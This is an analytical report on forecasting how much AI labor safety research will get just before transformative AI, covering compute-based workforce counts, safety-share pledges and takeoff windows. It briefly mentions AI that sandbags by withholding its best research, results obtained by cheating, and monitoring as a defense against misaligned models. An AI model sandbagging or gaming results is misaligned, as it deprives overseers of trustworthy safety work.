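# Forecasting how much AI labor safety research will have just before transformative AI

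## What is being forecast and how an estimate is built

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. One much-discussed route to it is building AI systems that can do AI research. Each generation of systems would help build the next, and progress could become very fast. Several AI companies and many AI safety researchers expect AI systems to do most of the safety research during that period. A forecast of AI safety labor estimates how much safety research those systems would do.

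### Takeoff and crunch time

Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, but writers define its start and end differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. In his 2014 scheme, which appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses narrower milestones, starting with an "Automated Coder" that can take over a developer's programming work and ending with AI that outperforms top human experts. This period lasts 18 months if nobody slows down, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not from data.

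Crunch time, or the window, is the period from the near-full automation of AI research until AI is too powerful for people to control. An earlier blog post, *Slowing AI*, applies the phrase "crunch time" loosely to the time shortly before developers deploy critical models. In an October 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described a period when AI has automated all or almost all research at the leading company. In her description, progress that would otherwise have taken ten years or more happens in a year or two, perhaps less. The systems at the start of the window may not be very dangerous, but they are already good researchers.

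The forecast depends on there being a window in which people can put AI to work on safety. If AI went from general competence to superintelligence within days, the amount of AI safety labor would be close to zero. Cotra also describes an unlucky order of events in which AI becomes excellent at improving AI while remaining poor at everything else, so little usable safety labor is available when the window opens. Cotra's default is a window of about a year.

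"Just before transformative AI" is a loose phrase, because the world may change a great deal before this period ends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes a similar point in discussing gradual and rapid takeoff, saying that under many assumptions AI has already transformed the world substantially by the time it reaches full human-level ability.

### What safety research consists of

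Safety research is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes in *An Alien Mind* as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. Some of it assumes that alignment may fail. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat monitoring and access control as a second line of defense in case a model turns out to be misaligned.

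For forecasting, the useful way to divide safety research is by how people check the results, roughly as Carlsmith does in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025).

Empirical safety research tests its results with experiments on AI systems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that make a model deceive less, and scored each attempt on public benchmarks.

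Formal research produces proofs that others can check. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists an example from Google DeepMind, a proof that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, which an observer can recover from the agent's behavior.

Conceptual research is work that is hard to check with experiments or proofs, such as deciding what alignment should mean. Carlsmith expects it to be harder to automate, mainly because people are worse at judging it.

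A single project can include work on both sides of these boundaries. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) classes benchmark design as conceptual, although the people who run experiments usually do it and often find it the hardest part. On that view, people had already finished the conceptual part of the deception experiment, and the agents automated the empirical part that remained. Cotton-Barratt also separates research from direct alignment work, which is engineering that makes one system better aligned, for instance by auditing its training data. Direct alignment work could use a lot of AI labor without adding much to general knowledge, so a forecast should state whether it counts this work.

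### The plan that makes the forecast matter

Developers say they will use AI to make later AI safe. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher and adds that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Pachocki lists "iterating with it on the alignment problem" among OpenAI's first priorities. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic says it is automating alignment research because safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Google DeepMind is more reserved. Shah, Irpan and colleagues say their approach does not mainly aim at an AI that can do safety research, but that people could adapt it for that purpose, and that AI may have to take on more safety tasks if progress accelerates.

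AI companies' plans contain few numbers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) found no company with a detailed, publicly auditable plan for its future automated researchers, and warned that companies would face an extremely strong pull to use them to build stronger models. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the companies make no quantitative claim about what fraction of their AI labor would go to safety.

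Carlsmith gives the main argument for having such a plan. If plentiful AI labor drives the development of stronger AI while safety depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans will run out of time unless the safety problem is small or developers hold back. Humans also don't need to solve the whole problem themselves. They could first aim for what Carlsmith, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier. An earlier forum post, *some thoughts on automating alignment research*, suggested that AI might vastly increase the labor spent on alignment before any AI was both able and motivated to take over.

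If this is right, the value of human safety work today depends partly on how much AI work comes later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, another forum post, opens with a blunt version of the claim, that most relevant work will happen at crunch time and present work is marginal, and replies that people who say so may lack ideas. As the title suggests, it matters whether human work adds to the later AI work or multiplies it. Suppose AI systems will do 10,000 researcher-years of safety work in the window. A human year spent now on a result those systems would have found anyway contributes about one part in 10,000. If the same year makes all the later work one percent more useful, it is worth a hundred researcher-years. A forecast of abundant AI labor therefore lowers the value of some human work and raises the value of other work, such as preparing good measures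 of success or starting projects with long lead times. A forecast of scarce AI labor does the reverse.

### The estimate as a product

The unit of AI labor is the researcher-equivalent, the amount of AI work that would replace one full-time human researcher of a stated skill level. The skill level matters because replacing a new graduate takes less AI work than replacing the head of a laboratory. One researcher-equivalent working for a year supplies one researcher-year.

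The total for the window is then a product, summed over time:

safety labor = sum over all months of (AI workforce × safety share × quality) ÷ 12

The AI workforce is the number of full-time AI workers that a developer, or all developers together, could run at once. The safety share is the fraction of a developer's AI labor and computing power that goes to safety research. Quality is the amount of useful research that one AI worker does, relative to the human researcher who serves as the standard. It can exceed one and can differ between empirical, formal and conceptual work. Carlsmith warns that it can also fall because AI systems pursuing goals of their own might withhold their best research, which is known as sandbagging. The sum runs from the start of the window to its end, and dividing by 12 converts researcher-months to researcher-years.

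In an interview, Cotra imagined a company with 100,000 "really smart human equivalents", of which perhaps 100, or 0.1 percent, work on safety. Gan's baseline puts 5 percent of computing power into safety research, which would be equivalent to 5,000 of the same workforce. Over 18 months, the first case gives 150 researcher-years and the second 7,500, a fifty-fold difference from the share alone. Neither share was measured. Cotra was describing how the plan might fail, and Gan was choosing a starting point for a model.

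It is easy to adjust for quality twice in this arithmetic, or not at all. Cotra's figure of 100,000 is already in human equivalents, so its quality factor is one, but raw running time still needs the adjustment. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. This ratio measures hours, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, so 3.1 is not the number of researchers replaced.

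The other mistake is using the wrong denominator for the safety share. Gan's 5 percent is a share of all the developer's computing power, of which 45 percent serves customers and 50 percent goes to building stronger models. Safety's share of research computing power alone is about 9 percent. If the 100,000 workers in the example are all researchers, the 9 percent figure applies and about 9,000 of them work on safety.

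Two forecasts with the same total labor can describe very different amounts of protection, depending on when the labor arrives. In Gan's scenario, installed computing power doubles every six months, so after 18 months a constant share for safety provides eight times as much computing power as at the start. If labor grows in step with computing power, four sevenths of all the safety labor in the window arrives in the last six months, when the systems are most dangerous and the least time remains to use the findings. Gan argues for spending more of the safety budget early, because early knowledge makes everything after it less dangerous.

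Errors in the factors also multiply. If the workforce, share, quality and window length are each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 81.

### From labor to progress

Researcher-years measure the labor that goes into safety research, but people want to know how much safer AI becomes, or at least how much faster safety research advances. To convert researcher-years into either of these, a forecaster needs a rule for how much progress a given amount of added labor produces. A thousand researchers may duplicate one another's work, wait for the same experiments to finish, or need results that can only be produced one after another. They also need computing power, and the more chips a developer uses to run AI researchers, the fewer it has left for the experiments those researchers propose.

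Gan's model assumes that the pace of research that makes AI stronger rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. Halving the computing power therefore cuts the pace to about 71 percent of its original level, and a hundred-fold increase raises it only ten-fold. The productivity of safety research is even less certain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the companion paper on which Gan's model builds, describes it as a number that nobody knows.

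Much confusion comes from running together more researchers, faster researchers and a faster field.

Research labor can grow because there are more researchers, as in OpenAI's count of agent-workdays, or because each person gets more done with AI than without it. In a March 2026 poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the median estimate among 130 research employees was that the company's Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Its engineers were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

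A speedup is how many times faster a field or a person progresses with AI than without it, and a speedup figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it describes. When a field speeds up, knowledge accumulates sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses this sense when it describes a century of technological progress in a decade, a 10x speedup. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study that also asked about a field, in this case whether AI progress could speed up 3x over the next few years, so that what took six years, from 2018 to 2024, would take two. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, gave it 8 percent.

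A large gain in one sense need not produce an equal gain in the next. Anthropic found that once its engineers produced more code, human review became the bottleneck. The company cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If AI did nine tenths of a project instantly but the last tenth took as long as before, the project would finish only ten times faster, however many AI workers joined it. OpenAI likewise expects the overall pace of its research to increase less than its output of code and experiments.

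### Which evidence bears on which quantity

Different kinds of evidence inform different parts of the estimate, and few inform more than one or two.

| Quantity | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| AI workforce | Arithmetic on chips and the cost of running models |
| Safety share | Company commitments; economic models of how developers divide computing power |
| Quality | Experiments in which AI agents carry out research; AI results in mathematics; expert scoring of research fields |
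| Length of the window | Takeoff models and the arguments for and against their assumptions |
| Conversion into progress | Economic models of research; measurements of how much AI speeds people up |

Some quantities in the table can be observed more directly than others. Analysts can count chips and researchers can time engineers today, but the length of the window depends on systems that do not yet exist. Experimental evidence falls in between. Chen and colleagues compared their AI agents with 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each, and the agents' best methods beat the humans'. This is direct evidence about quality on problems that can be scored automatically, but applying it to conceptual work requires an assumption that the experiment did not test.

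## Counting the AI workforce from computing power

AI labor runs on chips, and analysts can count chips before anyone has trained the models that will run on them. To estimate the size of the AI workforce, a forecaster estimates how much arithmetic a developer's chips do each second, divides by the arithmetic a model needs to produce a unit of text, and divides again by the amount of text per second that matches one person's work. This last divisor is by far the least certain of the three numbers.

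### Davidson's toy case

In September 2023 Tom Davidson, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave a talk at Anthropic on the risk that AI would speed up its own development. His slides, *AI accelerating AI progress*, illustrate the method with a toy calculation.

Suppose training an AI able to do all of an AI company's research takes 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and lasts four months. Four months is a little over ten million seconds, so the chips perform about 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

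The next number is the cost of running the model. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token takes one forward pass through the model. Researchers use a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling to choose the size of a model for a given amount of training, and the size determines the cost of a pass. Davidson puts that cost at 7 × 10¹² operations. (The simplest version of the rule gives 10¹³, which would lower the final count by about 30 percent.) Then:

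3 × 10²⁰ ÷ 7 × 10¹² ≈ 40 million forward passes a second

The developer needs no new hardware to do this, because the chips that trained the model can run it once training ends.

Davidson's imagined fleet is no longer large by the standards of leading AI companies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a background paper to a 2025 scenario, equates a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for four months. Davidson's run is ten times larger, so it would need about a million H100s for the same period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million.

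### From tokens to people

Davidson compared the 40 million passes with the hundreds of people who work on the most advanced systems at AI companies, but did not convert the passes into a headcount. That conversion depends on how many tokens per second it takes to do one person's work.

Ten tokens a second is roughly the speed of human thought put into words. At that rate, the chips match 4 million people at any given moment. If a model needs ten times as much text as a person to get the same result, the rate becomes 100 tokens a second and the chips match 400,000 people. Davidson raised the possibility that the first such AI could need a thousand forward passes to equal one second of human work, which would reduce the number to 40,000.

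AI also runs all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. An AI that matches one person's hourly output therefore does the work of about 4.2 full-time employees.

| Tokens per second that equal one person | People matched at any moment | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 million | 17 million |
| 100 | 400,000 | 1.7 million |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 170,000 |

The essay *Counting AGIs* quotes two similar estimates. One was that 300,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 were running in parallel, each producing ten words a second. The other came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected that by about 2027 a developer could run millions of copies of a model on the resources that trained it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

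The count depends heavily on software efficiency. If engineers find a way to run the same model on a tenth of the computing power, the workforce immediately grows tenfold, from 30 million to 300 million in Davidson's example. The same improvement to a 2023 chatbot would mostly have made it cheaper.

### Copies and speeds in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and that their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario's compute forecast describes the leading developer quarter by quarter and assumes that it uses 6 percent of its computing power to run AI researchers.

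The forecasters add up the chips' memory bandwidth (how fast they can read from memory), whereas Davidson adds up operations. To write each token, a chip has to read the model and a running record of the text so far from memory, and the speed of that reading usually limits output before the speed of the arithmetic does.

Their method also shows a choice that the toy case leaves out, which is whether to run many slow copies or a few fast ones. On a thousand of the specialized chips that the forecasters imagine for 2027, a developer could run anywhere from 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each to 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The fast arrangement produces about a fifteenth as many tokens in total, but a developer might still want it for work whose steps must be done in order. The scenario uses an arrangement between these extremes.

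| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies | Full-time workers, at 100 tokens a second per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million | 2.9 million |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million | 4.9 million |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million | 7.6 million |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million | 10.8 million |

The last two columns are simple multiplication and do not appear in the forecast. The forecasters describe the average speed as about 20 times human thinking. At 230 tokens a second, that implies a person thinks at about 11 tokens a second, so they are in effect using the generous rate from the toy case. At that rate, the workforce is about ten times larger than the last column shows. The comparison with human workers means little by the final quarter, when the AI in the scenario is superintelligent.

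The forecasters called their breakdown of how the leading company uses its chips a best guess, but their total for 2025 was close to Epoch AI's estimates. They expected the company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI are 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, an average of about 0.9 million if growth was steady.

### Epoch AI's digital workers

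Another approach starts from actual usage. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, asked how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could run on tasks its models could already do. They estimated that GPT-5, then the company's main model, was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day.

They reached that figure in two ways. First, OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ operations a day, and GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Second, ChatGPT users were sending about 4 billion messages a day, which gives about 20 trillion tokens after an allowance for business customers. Google's reported total of about 35 trillion tokens a day is in the same range. The GPT-5 estimate is between a seventieth and a twelfth of the computation per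 token in Davidson's toy case, so a real fleet can produce far more tokens than Chinchilla scaling would suggest.

Denain and colleagues then converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first uses human thinking speed, about 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make 19 trillion tokens the work of 80 million people. The second uses tasks from METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would be the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, they estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

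These totals compare a full day of machine output with an eight-hour human day, so they already include the gain from working at night. Multiplying them by 4.2 would count most of that gain twice.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents, meaning continuously running sessions of a model, could run at once at the end of 2027. AI chips need specialized fast memory, which is in short supply, so Li and Bye used projected memory shipments to estimate how many chips manufacturers could build, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range as 33 to 171 million agents running today's strongest models. Working nonstop, they would supply the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient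 open model.

These are world totals, but a safety forecast needs one developer's share. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If a leading developer has 10 percent in 2027 and uses 6 percent of that to run AI researchers, as in the AI 2027 scenario, it would have between 200,000 and 1 million agents. That scenario ends with 600,000 copies, which is in the middle of this range, but the agreement is only weak support for the estimate because the 6 percent comes from the same scenario.

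### How fast the capacity grows

These counts go out of date quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes largely from newer chips, which run agents better than one would expect from their raw speed. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) introduces the Inference Performance Index, the measure behind the estimate, and makes the same point about raw speed.

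At 4.6 times a year, the capacity doubles about every five and a half months, while raw computing power takes almost nine. A count based on operations, like Davidson's, would have underestimated a year's growth by a factor of about 1.8. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow, but if it held for an 18-month window, the workforce would grow tenfold even with no improvement in the models.

Everyone who buys chips, including customers, shares the growth in computing power. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was rising much faster than the capacity to produce them. OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development, so a developer that moves chips to AI researchers gives up revenue. Researchers inside the companies also compete for the chips. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly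 every month* values that use at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers.

### A second count, by price

A count in dollars avoids the question of tokens per person, at least at first. An experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) ran AI agents on a safety problem for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. (The section on experiments covers what the agents found.) At that price:

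$1 billion ÷ $22 ≈ 45 million agent-hours

45 million ÷ 2,000 hours in a working year ≈ 23,000 working years

That is about 5,200 agents running continuously for a year. Large developers can afford the $1 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and $1 billion is 2 percent of that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

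The price looks reasonable next to Li and Bye's figures. They calculated that if a fifth of the world's chips served paying customers at current prices, annual revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Dividing that by the hours the AI agents on those chips would work gives $9 to $92 an hour, depending on which ends of the revenue and hours ranges are paired.

The $22 per agent-hour covered experiments as well as thinking, but the experiments trained very small models, the larger of which had about 4 billion parameters. A safety project that has to train or test models near the frontier would spend much more per agent-hour. However, Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, a billion dollars in April 2027 would buy some 300,000 working years from agents as good as those of April 2026.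 Developers will probably want to use newer and more expensive models by then, so the number of hours is likely to rise by much less.

An agent-hour is an hour of running time, which may not equal an hour of human work. Denain and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10. An agent that costs $22 an hour might therefore do several human-hours of work per hour on a suitable task, though it may do none on an unsuitable one.

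### The human baseline

All these totals are much larger than the number of people doing the work now. Denain and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies had around 10,000 employees in total in October 2025, and they add that the number of researchers is lower.

The number of people working full-time on AI safety is smaller still. A reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate for 2025 is about a thousand worldwide, including policy work, but the number depends heavily on the definition. A strict count might include only people at organizations whose stated purpose is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. A looser count might add university groups that study the reliability of machine learning, or engineers who build filters for chatbots, and would be several times higher.

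The 23,000 working years that a billion dollars buys would be 23 times what a field of a thousand people works in a year. In the toy case at 100 tokens a second, 1 percent of the 1.7 million full-time workers would be 17 times the field. The next section covers what share safety would actually get, but these figures suggest that hours alone will not be the limit, since even a small allocation at one company could exceed the hours worked by the whole human field.

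### Where the arithmetic is weak

The hardware figures have smaller errors than the other inputs to the estimate. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, less than a factor of two. The number of agents each chip can run is becoming measurable. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, replays real coding sessions on a computer system to find how many agents the system can serve at once at an acceptable speed, and reports the result per megawatt.

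Estimates of how many tokens equal an hour of human work vary widely. The estimate based on human thinking speed is 30,000, and those based on METR tasks range from 100,000 to 1 million. Davidson's cautious case works out at 3.6 million, 120 times the first figure, and nobody has a principled way to choose among them. The right number also depends on the task. For example, Denain and colleagues point out that GPT-5 translates text using far fewer tokens than a human translator would think. Their evidence from METR concerns software, where tests can show whether the work is correct, so it is of very little help in estimating how many tokens a model would need to judge whether an argument about alignment is sound.

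Estimating the workforce without using tokens does not help much. Some forecasters have divided computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, often 10¹⁵ operations a second. By that method, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would equal only about 100,000 workers, one seventieth of the 7 million. But the brain estimate is very uncertain, and a model may be more or less efficient than the brain.

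Copies of one model also tend to produce similar ideas. In the Anthropic experiment, nine copies of the same model worked in parallel and could read one another's findings. When the researchers gave each copy a different starting point, even a vague one, the group did well. Without that, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still beat the human baseline. With 600,000 copies, someone would have to supply a great many different starting points. Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that progress with millions of virtual researchers may depend on how well anyone can divide and recombine their work. The section on turning labor into progress covers the loss from adding more researchers to the same problems.

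The chips are a harder constraint, because the toy case leaves none for experiments. If only 6 percent of the chips ran AI researchers, as in AI 2027, the count at 100 tokens a second would fall from 1.7 million full-time workers to about 100,000. AI 2027 holds the share at 6 percent because it forecasts that the leading company will have more research labor than it can use and too few chips for experiments. It raises the share going to experiments from 4 percent in 2024 to 35 percent at the end of 2027.

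Even so, the number of chips per researcher falls. For 2024 the forecasters assumed that OpenAI had about 10,000 H100s for experiments and 1,000 employees, or ten chips each. At the end of 2027 the scenario has 5.25 million H100-equivalents for experiments. The AI researchers then produce 258 million tokens a second, which equals the output of 26 million people thinking at human speed, about 10 tokens a second each. Each would have a fifth of a chip, one-fiftieth of the 2024 figure. If one person is counted as 100 tokens a second instead, each would have two chips. A headcount therefore overstates labor most in empirical research, where people need chips to get answers. It would overstate labor less in work that is mostly reasoning, such as mathematics.

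Finally, a copy has to be able to do the job. Davidson's calculation assumes an AI that can fully automate AI research, so it estimates the workforce on the day such an AI exists, without predicting when that will be. Denain and colleagues restrict their 7 million workers to tasks that AI can already do, and note that the models cannot do some tasks that people can, however much computing power is used to run them. Anthropic likewise does not regard its agents as general-purpose alignment scientists. It chose a problem with a single numerical score because such problems are unusually well suited to automation. The agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on one of its production models. The 23,000 working years that a billion dollars buys are years of this kind of work, and people would still have to choose the problems, build the scoring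 and throw out results obtained by cheating.

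## What share of AI labor safety research would get

A developer could run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers and assign almost none of them to safety. Executives decide the split and can change it from quarter to quarter. Developers have given few figures for it, and the best-known one comes from a promise that OpenAI, by most accounts, did not keep.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years and a plan much like the ones developers describe today. The team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. OpenAI also pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had obtained so far to the problem over those four years.

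OpenAI disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never got close to 20 percent. It had an ordinary budget that the company reassessed each quarter, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. These sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the allocation at one to two percent, often on the company's oldest hardware.

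The pledge was also badly worded. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, or 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's stock of chips kept growing, about 4.5-fold in 2025 alone by Epoch AI's estimates. If the stock had tripled every year, a fifth of the July 2023 chips, running nonstop, would have been 7 percent of the total after one year and less than 1 percent after three. OpenAI could have kept the pledge and still had a tiny safety share just before transformative AI. A pledge meant to protect that share has to be a percentage of current computing power.

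In OpenAI's defense, the pledge was to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and the company expected many teams to contribute, so work by other teams might have counted toward it. OpenAI did not make this argument to Kahn, whose requests for comment it did not answer. After Leike resigned, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories of how to make later ones safe. Such testing is safety work, but the pledge was for research on much stronger systems.

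Kahn's sources also thought the team depended on Sutskever. He had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and lost influence when Altman returned, and nobody else on the team had the standing to argue for its chips. One source, however, said the shortage began earlier.

### What developers say now

Cotra told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expected AI to do more and more of their safety work, though some were more explicit than others about a crunch time. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, wrote in his introduction that none had made a quantitative commitment about the fraction of AI labor they would redirect to safety.

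Future of Life Institute's *Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), published the next month, came to a similar conclusion after reviewers looked for each company's plan for keeping very powerful AI under control. They found no public quantitative safety plan from OpenAI and no explicit strategy from Google DeepMind for ensuring control or alignment, though they noted that Google DeepMind regularly updated its research and planning. That seems harsh on Google DeepMind, whose researchers had published a long strategy paper that April. But that paper includes AI that does safety research only as a possible adaptation of its strategy, so it gives forecasters no estimate of the share of AI labor that safety research would get. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, a forum post, describes the Google plan as relying on a "bootstrapper" AI that helps align its successors. According to the post,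 the plan can succeed if people can align the bootstrapper, if they can easily spot its misalignment, or if it doesn't need to be aligned. Success also depends on how much work the bootstrapper gets to do, which the post doesn't treat as a condition.

The companies published a good deal more in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, lists alignment research as one of three areas to strengthen, along with monitoring and the security of its research environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes how the company contains, tests and monitors its models from training to release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, including public information and advocacy for regulation as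 well as research. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation under five headings, which do not include a minimum share for safety: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier.

Cotra's observation still appears to hold in December 2026. All three developers plan to use AI for safety, but none has publicly committed to devoting a specific share of its AI labor to it. Any share they did state would need discounting, because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice. It found that public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct.

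### The first measured share

Since Cotra spoke, Anthropic has published a measurement of how much of its computing power goes to safety. In September 2026 its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety used about 6 percent of the company's research and development computing power in the week of July 13 to 20, and AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent.

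Six percent is somewhat less than the 9 percent of research computing power that Gan's model assumes, and sixty times the 0.1 percent of workers in Cotra's pessimistic guess. The comparison with Cotra's figure is loose because that figure is a share of labor rather than computing power. Anthropic itself warned about this difference, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements. Safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so 6 percent of computing power may correspond to a larger share of the effort.

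The fraction of AI-driven work that was safety work, which a forecaster would most like to know, can't be determined from the two percentages. It could be anywhere from zero, if none of the safety work was AI-driven, to a half, if all of it was. A single week can also be unrepresentative, since one large training run could push every other percentage down.

The measurement is most useful as the first in a series. By August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI, was leading about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, though it did none of that work with full autonomy. If AI labor grows that fast while safety's share stays at 6 percent, safety labor grows, but so does the labor that makes AI stronger. Cotra doubts that a large company can suddenly raise the share at the critical moment, and hopes developers will raise it on a schedule as models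 improve. Cotra also wants them to report separately how they divide human labor, internal use of AI and fine-tuning (further training of existing models) between safety and making AI stronger.

Some numbers that look like a safety research share measure something else. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August on new systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Monitoring uses compute for safety but produces little research. If a developer uses 20 units of compute on monitoring for every 100 units of other work, monitoring takes 17 percent of the total. The developer could then report a 17 percent safety share even if it had no human or AI safety researchers.

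### Why the share depends on a developer's lead

Cotra thinks that if the plan to use AI for safety fails, the most likely reason is that companies never make a large shift toward it. When the time came to shift, they would face "tremendous pressure" from competitors to stay ahead. A developer that moves computing power from making AI stronger to making it safe loses ground to its rivals, so it can move only as much as its lead allows unless it is willing to fall behind.

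A rough calculation shows how much difference the lead makes. Take Gan's baseline, in which 91 percent of research computing power goes to stronger AI and 9 percent to safety, and Gan's assumption that the pace of progress rises with the square root of computing power. Suppose the window would last 12 months at full speed and total computing power stays constant. A developer that wants to spend its whole lead on safety, and finish level with its nearest rival, can then set:

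safety share = 1 − 0.91 × (12 ÷ (12 + lead in months))²

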